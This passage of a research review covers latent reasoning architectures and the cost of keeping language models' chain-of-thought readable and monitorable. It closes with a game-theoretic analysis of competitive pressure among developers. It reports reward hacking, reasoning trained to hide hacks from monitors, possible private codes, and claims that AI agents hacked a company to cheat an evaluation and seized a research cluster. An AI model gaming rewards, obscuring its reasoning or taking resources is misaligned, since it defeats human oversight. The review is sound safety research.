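Here N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_loop counts those in the loop, and r is the number of runs. Running a block again would add nothing if φ were 0 and would be as good as adding a new block if φ were 1. The fit gave φ = 0.46, so a block that runs four times counts as 1.9 blocks but takes as much computation as four.

At equal compute the looped models therefore did worse, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two runs and 0.09 to 0.12 nats with eight. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million but used as much training compute as one with a billion, about 1.7 times as much as it should have needed. The gap was similar in a test with 20 times the compute of the largest main experiments. Better designs can narrow the gap. Carrying two parallel streams of information between runs raised φ to 0.65, while the memory-saving shortcut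 that Huginn also used lowered it to 0.38.

These figures measure average prediction, but loops may help more with reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which looped models had higher loss and weaker factual knowledge but equal or better scores on reasoning tests. Their own models were too small to show consistent differences on reasoning, and the researchers consider the question unresolved.

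*Parcae* (2026) gives a more favourable account of looping because it holds the parameter count fixed. With that count fixed, the best use of extra training compute was to increase loops and data together. This helps a developer who is short of memory, but each token then takes more computation when people use the model. Adding loops after training also brought diminishing gains. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds to the delay before each token and that, in standard software, the memory for attention also grows with the number of loops.

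Recurrent depth gives a model more computation, but so far it has not been an efficient way to do so. We can learn little from its benchmark scores about how much information text leaves out.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds its top-layer hidden state back in along with each chosen token, comes much closer to measuring that. It does one pass per token like an ordinary model and still writes ordinary text. Wang and colleagues combine the hidden state and the token as follows:

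input = (W_h × h) ⊙ σ(W_e × e)

The vector h is the previous top-layer state, e is the vector of the chosen token, and W_h and W_e are learned matrices. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how strongly each part of the hidden state comes through. The researchers chose this form so that the model couldn't ignore the hidden state and use only the token, although in a small test a plain sum of the two worked just as well.

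The two extra multiplications slowed text generation by only about 2%, but training is harder. An ordinary transformer can learn from all 8,192 positions of a training text at once, because every input token is known in advance. With feedback, the input at position 100 depends on the hidden state at position 99, which depends on the one at position 98, and so on back to the start. Exact training would therefore have to go through the text one position at a time.

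Wang and colleagues approximate this with a few passes over the whole text:

1. The first pass is ordinary and gives a top-layer state at every position.
2. The second pass combines each token with the state that the first pass computed one position earlier.
3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

All positions still run in parallel within each pass, and the loss counts the predictions from every pass. With three passes, the model learns how a hidden state affects the next two tokens, but in use the chain of hidden states runs for hundreds of tokens. Models trained on only one and two passes became unstable beyond two passes. Giving 3% of the training batches a third pass kept a 200-billion-token run stable even over 1,000 rounds of feedback. The same approach failed at 400 billion tokens, and the researchers had to add more passes. They don't know why three are usually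 enough.

To limit the expense, they spent the first 75% of training on ordinary single passes. The 200-billion-token run then used two passes for 22% of its tokens and three for the last 3%, which makes

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

passes on average. One 400-billion-token run followed the same schedule, and another used three passes for the whole last quarter, an average of 1.5. All of the models had a billion parameters.

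### What the wider channel is worth

The finished model can also run as an ordinary transformer, so the researchers could switch the feedback off and compare the same weights with and without it. This is the cleanest available measure of the wider channel's effect, since both versions do almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic per token.

The table gives scores after the models had learned to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests on which a model gets three attempts at each problem. Compute is the number of training tokens multiplied by the average number of passes. It includes 18 billion tokens of later training, in which the feedback models used three passes and the standard models used one.

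| Model | Compute (billions) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 200B tokens | 218 | 62.9 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 45.3 |
| Standard, 400B | 418 | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 50.0 |
| Standard, 1,000B | 1,018 | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 52.4 |
| 200B, feedback off | 310 | 64.5 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 38.4 | 47.3 |
| 200B, feedback on | 310 | 67.9 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 39.8 | 49.6 |
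| 400B (1.28 passes), feedback off | 566 | 67.9 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 40.5 | 50.2 |
| 400B (1.28 passes), feedback on | 566 | 71.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 40.6 | 51.0 |
| 400B (1.5 passes), feedback off | 654 | 68.1 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 49.9 |
| 400B (1.5 passes), feedback on | 654 | 70.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 |

Switching the feedback on raised the average score by about one to two points. This small gain looks real, because even with the feedback off, the models did about as well as standard models trained on the same text, or better. However, chance alone could move a score on 500 problems by about two points, and no training run was repeated. The improvement on GSM8K is the most convincing, because it was close to three points in all three models.

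In a third way of running the model, it reads the prompt twice, so that the hidden states feed back there too. This brought the last model's average to 53.3, above the standard model with 1,000 billion tokens. But it also doubles the computation spent on reading the prompt, so the gain may come partly from that and not only from the wider channel. The same is true of the model's gains in loss and on multiple-choice tests, which depend on extra passes over the prompt.

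The saving is much smaller in compute than in training text. A model that performs as if it had been trained on about 1.5 times as much text, but takes 1.28 passes per token, is about 1.17 times as compute-efficient. If it takes 1.5 passes per token, it saves no compute.

The scores in the table support a slightly higher estimate. With feedback on, the 200-billion-token model nearly matches the standard model trained on twice as much text, while using about three quarters of the compute. Interpolating between the standard models in the same way for all three gives a net gain of 1.1 to 1.3 times. This estimate rests on four tests, and the largest standard model was trained with batches four times the size of the others', which may have affected its scores. Where good text is scarcer than compute, as Wang and colleagues expect it to become, the larger figure is the relevant one.

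Passing information back through words may reduce capability more than this small difference suggests. The models used feedback only in the last quarter of their main training, and in smaller tests a longer period brought larger gains. They also learned from solutions that spell everything out, which does little to train a model to keep information in its hidden state.

Some evidence suggests that a model will reason outside text when it can. Before instruction training, and without worked examples, the 200-billion-token model often wrote less with feedback on. Asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, it stated that the fraction is 0.274 and answered, whereas with feedback off it wrote several hundred tokens of long division. The effect faded once the model had seen ordinary written solutions. It was uneven even among the base models, where feedback shortened the median answer from 486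 to 467 tokens on MATH-500 but lengthened it from 96 to 108 on HumanEval. The researchers suggest letting the model learn from its own shorter solutions, which nobody has tried with this design.

### Errors, exploration and reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues tested whether choosing tokens removes small errors by adding random noise to two versions of GPT-2. The version that reasoned in text kept its accuracy until the noise was large enough to change which token it chose, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. The Coconut version began to lose accuracy with the slightest noise, and lost it faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

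They explain this by how strongly a model commits to one option. They take the probability of its most likely next token, p, and prove that this token's score leads the runner-up's by at least

ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.99 the lead is at least 4.6, so only large disturbances can change the choice. At p = 0.6 the lead can be as small as 0.4. The Coconut model's p was between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K. Zou and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning suits exploration because it keeps several options open, and that text suits exact calculation.

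The claim about calculation has good support. The claim about exploration depends on Coconut's 97% score on ProsQA, and Zou and colleagues omit the controls that scored almost as high without any hidden states. The formula also gives only the minimum lead. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over a hundred others, that token has a large lead, even though the formula guarantees only a small one.

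They also try to prove that latent reasoning can't be learned without a staged curriculum. The proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that a model trained without the curriculum will practise on hidden states worse than the best possible ones, then shows that its performance stays below the best possible. The experimental evidence is better. Without the stages, Coconut did no better on GSM8K than a model that answered immediately, and its accuracy on ProntoQA, an easier logic test, fell from 99.8% to 52.4%.

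Recurrent models can fail in other ways. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two large training runs before they succeeded in training Huginn. In the first, the loop mixed positions until every token in a text had the same hidden state. In the second, the model learned early on to ignore the loop's state, so repeating the loop 32 times gave the same result as running it once. Neither problem had appeared in small trials.

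Training time is a more basic obstacle. To learn from a solution with n hidden states, Coconut needs n + 1 passes that must run one after another. This is manageable with six hidden states. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens on a competition problem can learn from the finished text in one parallel pass, but with 20,000 hidden states it would need 20,001 sequential passes. The full-bandwidth transformer avoids these sequential passes only by approximating.

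Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. This works only if the attempts differ. Choosing tokens at random provides that variety, while a hidden state is the same every time the model starts from the same question. *TARPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Qwen2.5-7B, which reasoned either in text or in weighted averages of token vectors. On five sets of mathematics problems, both versions got about 56% right on a single attempt. With 32 attempts, the text version solved 83% of the problems at least once, while the version using averages solved only 65%.

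Zhang and colleagues let the model choose at every step between a token and an average, and used reinforcement learning to train both the choice and the model. Because the choice is random, the attempts vary again. The model scored 62.9% on a single attempt, compared with 62.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on text. The smaller models also gained about half a point. In a separate test on science and programming questions, a 3-billion-parameter version wrote 18% fewer tokens and scored 1.5 points higher. The method makes latent steps compatible with reinforcement learning, but it hardly improves on text.

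The full-bandwidth transformer produces varied attempts more easily because it still samples tokens. Developers often save time by reusing attempts from a slightly older version of a model, but the full-bandwidth transformer has difficulty learning from these. The current model has to calculate how likely it would have been to write each token, which depends on hidden states it never computed. Wang and colleagues propose reusing the old states or estimating new ones with two or three parallel passes. The estimates look accurate, but the researchers haven't trained a model with either method.

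### How far the results reach

None of these results comes from a model near the frontier. The full-bandwidth models have a billion parameters, and Huginn has 3.5 billion. The experiments with averaged token vectors reach 7 or 8 billion, but they adapt finished models rather than train new ones. As late as November 2026, *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested its method for speeding up looped models on Huginn and on Ouro, another public family of about the same size. Developers may have better unpublished evidence.

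Wang and colleagues expect feedback to help larger models more, because a state that has passed through more layers contains more that the lower layers can use. But feedback could also help larger models less, because a deeper network can finish more of its reasoning in a single pass, leaving less to feed back. The small models in these experiments typically wrote a few hundred tokens per answer, while a capable reasoning model may write tens of thousands and so use the feedback channel far more often. Small benefits or errors at each step could add up over such a long answer.

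## What it costs to keep written reasoning readable

Keeping a model's reasoning in text avoids the training problems of latent reasoning, but the text may not stay readable. Initial training ties a model's words to ordinary usage, but reinforcement learning then rewards right answers whether or not anyone can follow the steps.

### How the text drifts

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

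The training method makes such changes easy. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a reward. The software then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

and makes every token of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Everything in the right attempts benefits, including a stray Chinese phrase or a pointless repetition. Odd wording that helps will spread, because right attempts contain it more often. Odd wording that does nothing gains in some attempts and loses in others, but these effects cancel only on average, so the style can still wander.

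DeepSeek's method also slightly penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which should help preserve its writing style. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps the style could gradually move far from the original.

Language mixing seems to spread partly because it helps models solve problems. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained in this way, switched languages in 77% of its answers to maths problems in Chinese, compared with 9% for a related model without such training. In another model's training run, mixing became more common over time, and attempts that mixed languages did better than other attempts at the same problem. Some switches have an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" takes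 one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous.

### A reward for staying in one language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a second reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If a correct answer scores 1, a correct solution with 90% of its words in the target language scores 1.9, and a wrong solution entirely in the target language scores 1. Correctness still matters more. But when all 16 attempts are correct, the language reward alone determines which ones training strengthens.

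DeepSeek tested the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. The test covered only one small model, so the loss could be different for R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

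Forcing an already trained model to use one language can do more damage. When Li and colleagues restricted QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese, its accuracy on Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. The model had no chance to adapt to the restriction, just as GPT-4 had no chance to adapt to the sparse autoencoder inserted into it. But the same restriction raised QwQ's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, which the model had probably seen mostly in Chinese.

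The language a model reasons in seems to affect its accuracy more than whether it keeps to one language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gave models prompts in 15 languages and found that forcing them to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that reasoning only in Korean made models less accurate, and that reasoning in English with key terms left in Korean did best in most cases. Developers whose models reason best in English may therefore lose little accuracy by requiring it.

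Consistency in one language is also a weak measure of readability. A bilingual person can read text that mixes languages, and other readers can use a translation program. But a passage can be entirely in English and still be meaningless. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which would earn full marks for consistency in English.

### Whether the strange text does useful work

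Removing strange text lowers accuracy only if the text does something that clear text couldn't. It might be a shorthand that carries information. It might carry no information but still help, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. Or it might be a useless habit left over from training. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* favours this last explanation, drift, for o3's strange phrases, because an efficient code wouldn't repeat the same word several times in a row.

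*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) seemed to show that reinforcement learning often produces gibberish. Its most striking results came from R1, which Jozdien ran through an outside host. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with a different host in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. In both versions, R1 answered 100 hard science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how hard R1's reasoning was to read.

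| R1's results | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning that scored 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

Hard questions might cause both gibberish and mistakes, so nostalgebraist also compared the two hosts on the questions where the original reasoning was least legible. R1 got 78% of those wrong with the first host and 48% with the second. Most of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a faulty installation, and it did not make the model more accurate. Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the evidence did not support some of the study's conclusions.

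Some of the other results may still be valid. Models were less accurate when they had to answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and Jozdien still thinks the illegible parts are somewhat useful to them. But removing those parts also leaves the model with a text unlike those it learned to write, which could lower accuracy even if the removed parts were useless.

Another of Jozdien's experiments is more relevant to whether readability reduces accuracy, because it compares strange reasoning with clear reasoning rather than with no reasoning. Jozdien sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right, though legible reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others. If this result holds for models hosted correctly, a developer could choose the more legible attempts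 and lose little accuracy on average. We can't tell from it what would happen if the developer trained a model to write only such attempts.

### Solutions that are easy to check

An older experiment trained directly for readability and found a large loss of accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

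The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a verifier that had used about a thousandth of its training compute. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier rated highly, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

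The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in its next round, so tricks that had worked before soon stopped working. This kept the helpful prover from earning high ratings with solutions that merely looked convincing.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could check the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as that of a model trained purely for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax".

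When the verifier used as much training compute as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard for people to follow, and when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth as much, training became unstable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues more generally that developers should judge reasoning partly by its effect on weaker models that must read it.

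Kim and Lee avoided the loss by training two models, a solver that learned only to get right answers and a translator that learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. With Llama 2 7B, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained with roughly OpenAI's method scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

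The translator preserves accuracy by letting the solver reason in any text, readable or not. The translation only has to reach the same answer. A clear proof is enough to check that answer, but an overseer who wants to know why the model chose it would still have to read the solver's text. OpenAI's original method has a milder form of the same limitation, because Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether people can check a solution, regardless of how the model found it.

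### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's later work measures something closer to what an overseer needs. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests this in 24 environments. The usual score is

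share of real cases the monitor detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that detects 80% of the cases in which a model used a hint and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that always raises an alarm scores 0, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI trained a family of models with initial training compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and programming. Each model could run at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and a monitor could learn more from the small model's text. This is probably because a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

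Matching the large model's score with the small one takes extra compute when people use the model. Suppose the small model has a tenth of the parameters, so each token takes about a tenth of the arithmetic. If it writes 15 times as many tokens to reach the same score, it uses 1.5 times the compute. A developer could instead use that extra compute to let the large model reason for longer, and it would then score somewhat higher than the small one. That difference in score is the monitorability tax, measured in capability. OpenAI describes the exchange as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

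That description probably covers the favourable cases. The exchange is available only when a smaller model can solve the task, so it offers little to a developer who already needs its largest model at full effort. OpenAI also leaves out waiting time, which can matter when a model must write many more tokens in sequence. Each model in the family came from a single training run, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the exchange might be worse on unfamiliar work.

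A developer can wait to ask a model for some of its reasoning until there is a reason to look closer. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The monitor was more accurate when it read the models' reasoning about these questions, especially if they had reasoned only briefly the first time. The models' direct replies helped less than the reasoning behind them.

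### Monitorability as a by-product

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative without anyone aiming for it. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the cause by training two small models on different mixtures of problems. The rewards covered only whether the model completed the task and used the right format. The table gives the highest average monitorability score that each model reached:

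| Training problems | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Following instructions only | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| All four together | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| The first three, then instructions | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Adding instruction-following problems to the mixture raised monitorability, and the models' average task scores also improved during training. This is the best evidence that some readability can be gained without losing capability. However, training only on instructions substantially reduced the smaller model's capability. The models in the last row may also have benefited from longer training, since they had 1,200 steps and the others had 800.

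Most of the gains in monitorability came in the first 300 steps. Xiong and colleagues measured these gains from the starting score to the highest score in that period, which exaggerates the improvement because the highest of several noisy scores will usually exceed the first by chance. After step 300, monitorability fell slightly in the models trained only on mathematics.

Two other results suggest that frontier developers may get less of the free improvement, because they train their models on hard problems with long reasoning. When Xiong and colleagues let the smaller model write up to 8,192 tokens per attempt in training, its average monitorability was 0.29, compared with 0.36 at 4,096 tokens. Training on hard problems gave 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. The result on length doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how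 long a finished model reasoned, not the limit during training.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in monitorability reflects a closer link between reasoning and answer. As monitorability rose, the models' answers drew more on the original question and often less on the written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could give a false sense of security. They also edited the conclusions of the written reasoning to see whether the answers changed to match. In the larger model, the checkpoints that did well on this test mostly had high monitorability too, but in the smaller model the two measures often diverged outside mathematics.

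### Why rewarding readable text can backfire

Rewarding a model for written reasoning that a grader finds clear may not make the reasoning behind its answers any clearer, because the grader sees only the text. The model can earn the same reward by reasoning in clear steps or by writing clear steps that have little to do with how it reaches the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that even training that grades only the final output can make reasoning look better than it is, because the same model writes both.

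Readers can't easily correct for this by judging which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning influenced the result and tested whether the text alone revealed the important steps. The text revealed them reasonably well when the model's answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried a reward that involves no judgement of how the text looks. The model writes several chains of thought for one question, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain of thought is

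[ln p(output, given its own reasoning) − ln(average p(output) over all the sampled reasoning)] / output length

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the top line is 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict what the model will do. Because the model itself does the predicting, it could also earn this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage that, the researchers added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

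They tested the method on gpt-oss-120b after training it to reason more briefly. A language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On hard science questions, the shortening had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The method raised it to about 3.66 and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the drop in score and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy on that test and on a broad test of knowledge stayed the same or improved.

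The method therefore restored some readability with a fraction of the tokens of the original reasoning. But the scores measure whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the output and whether a person could follow them, not whether the model used those steps.

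## Why competition could wear readability away

Cheap methods for keeping a model readable help only if developers use them. According to one argument, competition will push every developer to give up readability, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept it:

1. A readable model is less capable than an unreadable one that costs the same to build and run.
2. Buyers reward capability.
3. The harm from unreadable models falls largely on people other than the developer.
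4. No developer can bind its rivals to keep their models readable.
5. Each developer therefore drops the constraint.

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, applies this reasoning to the chain of thought and calls it a coordination problem. Written reasoning is the readability constraint that leading developers already use, so it is the one they could drop under competitive pressure. The same argument helps explain why developers might never adopt sparse weights or layers of named concepts.

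### How well the premises hold

How much capability a developer gives up depends on where the readability constraint applies. OpenAI's sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, while feeding hidden states back alongside the text made small models only 1.1 to 1.3 times as compute-efficient. But developers act on what they expect from larger models. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reports that a group of technical AI safety researchers gave a median guess of a tenfold efficiency gain from latent reasoning by the time of artificial general intelligence, with huge disagreement among them. It predicts that unreadable reasoning "will probably just win out" if the penalty for staying readable exceeds roughly threefold.

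Buyers notice whether a model fixes their code and what it costs, but they can't easily tell how safe it is, so they can't easily reward safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares them to airline customers, who can't evaluate aviation software. A developer could also drop readability just to offer the same performance at a lower price. How much this matters depends on how much a developer gains by being ahead. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever is first, but acknowledge that there may be none, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

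Some of the harm falls on the developer itself. *What is neuralese?*, an essay from September 2026, says that OpenAI's agents hacked into another company to cheat on an evaluation, and that one of its models also took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. Still, a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay, so the threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also profit from speed, most plausibly avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of the harm they cause. The third premise therefore depends on the law, which legislators could change.

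A developer can't bind its rivals alone, but developers can agree to keep reasoning readable, and governments could require it by law or refuse to buy models without it. Voluntary norms are easier to arrange but tend to have exceptions. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal", a condition that a developer losing customers can say isn't met.

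National rules face a similar objection. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that American developers can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A readability rule is less restrictive than a pause, but the same objection applies if it makes models much less capable. An agreement that later collapses could be worse than none, because developers might suddenly apply huge amounts of compute to the newly permitted designs, causing a dangerous jump in capability.

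### A game with two developers

The argument is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose two developers each choose whether to keep their models readable, and the table shows what one of them earns:

| | Rival keeps readability | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep readability | 10 | 3 |
| Drop it | 12 | 6 |

If the rival keeps readability, a developer earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops it, the developer earns 6 by dropping it too and 3 by keeping it. Dropping it is better in either case, so both developers drop readability and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it.

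These payoffs are invented, but they could arise as follows. If only one developer drops readability, it gains 4 from extra business and its rival loses 5. Each unreadable model also lowers each developer's payoff by 2, for instance through accidents that damage the whole industry. The developer that drops readability then earns 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, and its rival earns 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, and each earns 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The table omits harm to the public because neither developer bears it.

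Readability may also bring a private benefit, v, to any developer that keeps it, whatever its rival does. This raises the payoffs in the top row to 10 + v and 3 + v:

| Private benefit v | Keep or drop if the rival keeps | Keep or drop if the rival drops | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 or 12 | 4 or 6 | Always drop |
| 2.5 | 12.5 or 12 | 5.5 or 6 | Do what the rival does |
| 3.5 | 13.5 or 12 | 6.5 or 6 | Always keep |

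When v is 2.5, the outcome depends on what each developer believes about the other. Askell and colleagues give a general rule for such games, which is to cooperate if the expected payoff is higher. If p is the probability that the rival keeps readability, a developer should keep it when

p(10 + v) + (1 − p)(3 + v) > 12p + 6(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 3 − v. At v = 2.5, a developer should keep readability if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Below v = 2, no amount of trust is enough, and above v = 3, trust is unnecessary.

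A false belief can therefore start a race that neither developer wants. Suppose v is 2.5 and both developers intend to keep readability, but a rumour convinces one that its rival is only 40% likely to keep it. That developer expects 0.4 × 12.5 + 0.6 × 5.5 = 8.3 from keeping readability and 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 6 = 8.4 from dropping it, so it drops readability. Once the rival finds out, its best response is to do the same, which leaves each developer with 6 instead of 12.5.

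Developers may well have to rely on rumours about their rivals' models. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts that a news report in September 2026 described OpenAI's Astra as having an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Outsiders had no direct evidence at the time of how much unreadable computation the model did. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* recommends externally verified disclosures, which would give rivals better evidence.

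The choice is also less clear-cut in practice than in the game. A developer can loop a few layers, then a few more, and describe each step as compatible with readable reasoning. *What is neuralese?* reports that some researchers fear readability will erode gradually in this way. Askell and colleagues point out that without a clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement, other companies don't know when to respond.

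Developers also face the choice again with each new model, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Take the original game, with no private benefit, and suppose each round matters 80% as much as the one before. A developer that keeps readability forever alongside its rival earns

10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 50

If a developer secretly drops readability, it earns 12 per round until its rival notices and does the same, then 6 per round. Its total is 47.7 if the change goes unnoticed for four rounds and 50.2 if for five. The threat of retaliation can therefore protect readability even when v is zero, but only if developers can detect a change soon enough.

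### What a developer gains from readability

Developers benefit from readability partly because it helps them find mistakes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that written reasoning can reveal when a model failed a test because of a bug in the testing software, or passed because it had memorised the answer. A developer that misses such errors may spend money fixing the wrong thing. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid showed how valuable finding mistakes can be, though with structured records and much simpler models.

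Readable reasoning also helps developers catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for instance by exploiting a faulty test instead of solving the problem. Models often state in their reasoning that they are about to do this. OpenAI found that in almost every setting it studied, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Catching reward hacking benefits the developer directly, because a model that learned to cheat on programming tests is a worse programmer.

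Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures on how easily developers can lose this benefit. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures don't measure the value of catching a hack, and other checks would have found some of the hacks even without readable reasoning.

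The evidence on customers' trust is weaker. Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for a safer product if they can recognise one, but Askell and colleagues do not estimate how much more they would pay for safer AI. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers showed customers the reasoning to earn their trust, they would have more reason to train it to look harmless. Such training could gain trust while removing the information that made readability useful.

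Readability could bring a more dependable benefit in regulated uses. If hospitals or government agencies can buy only readable models, a developer that drops readability loses those sales whatever its rivals do. The size of this benefit depends on how much these customers spend and whether the rules require readable reasoning itself or only a plausible explanation. Guide Labs evidently expects customers to pay for interpretable models, but Steerling-8B's performance doesn't show how many will.

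Nobody has measured these benefits on the same scale as the profit from a more capable model, so we can't tell whether v for real developers is closer to 1, 2.5 or 3.5. Some benefits also don't count fully towards v. For example, a developer reading its model's reasoning might discover an early sign of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Publishing that discovery would help every other developer too.

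### What models of safety races add

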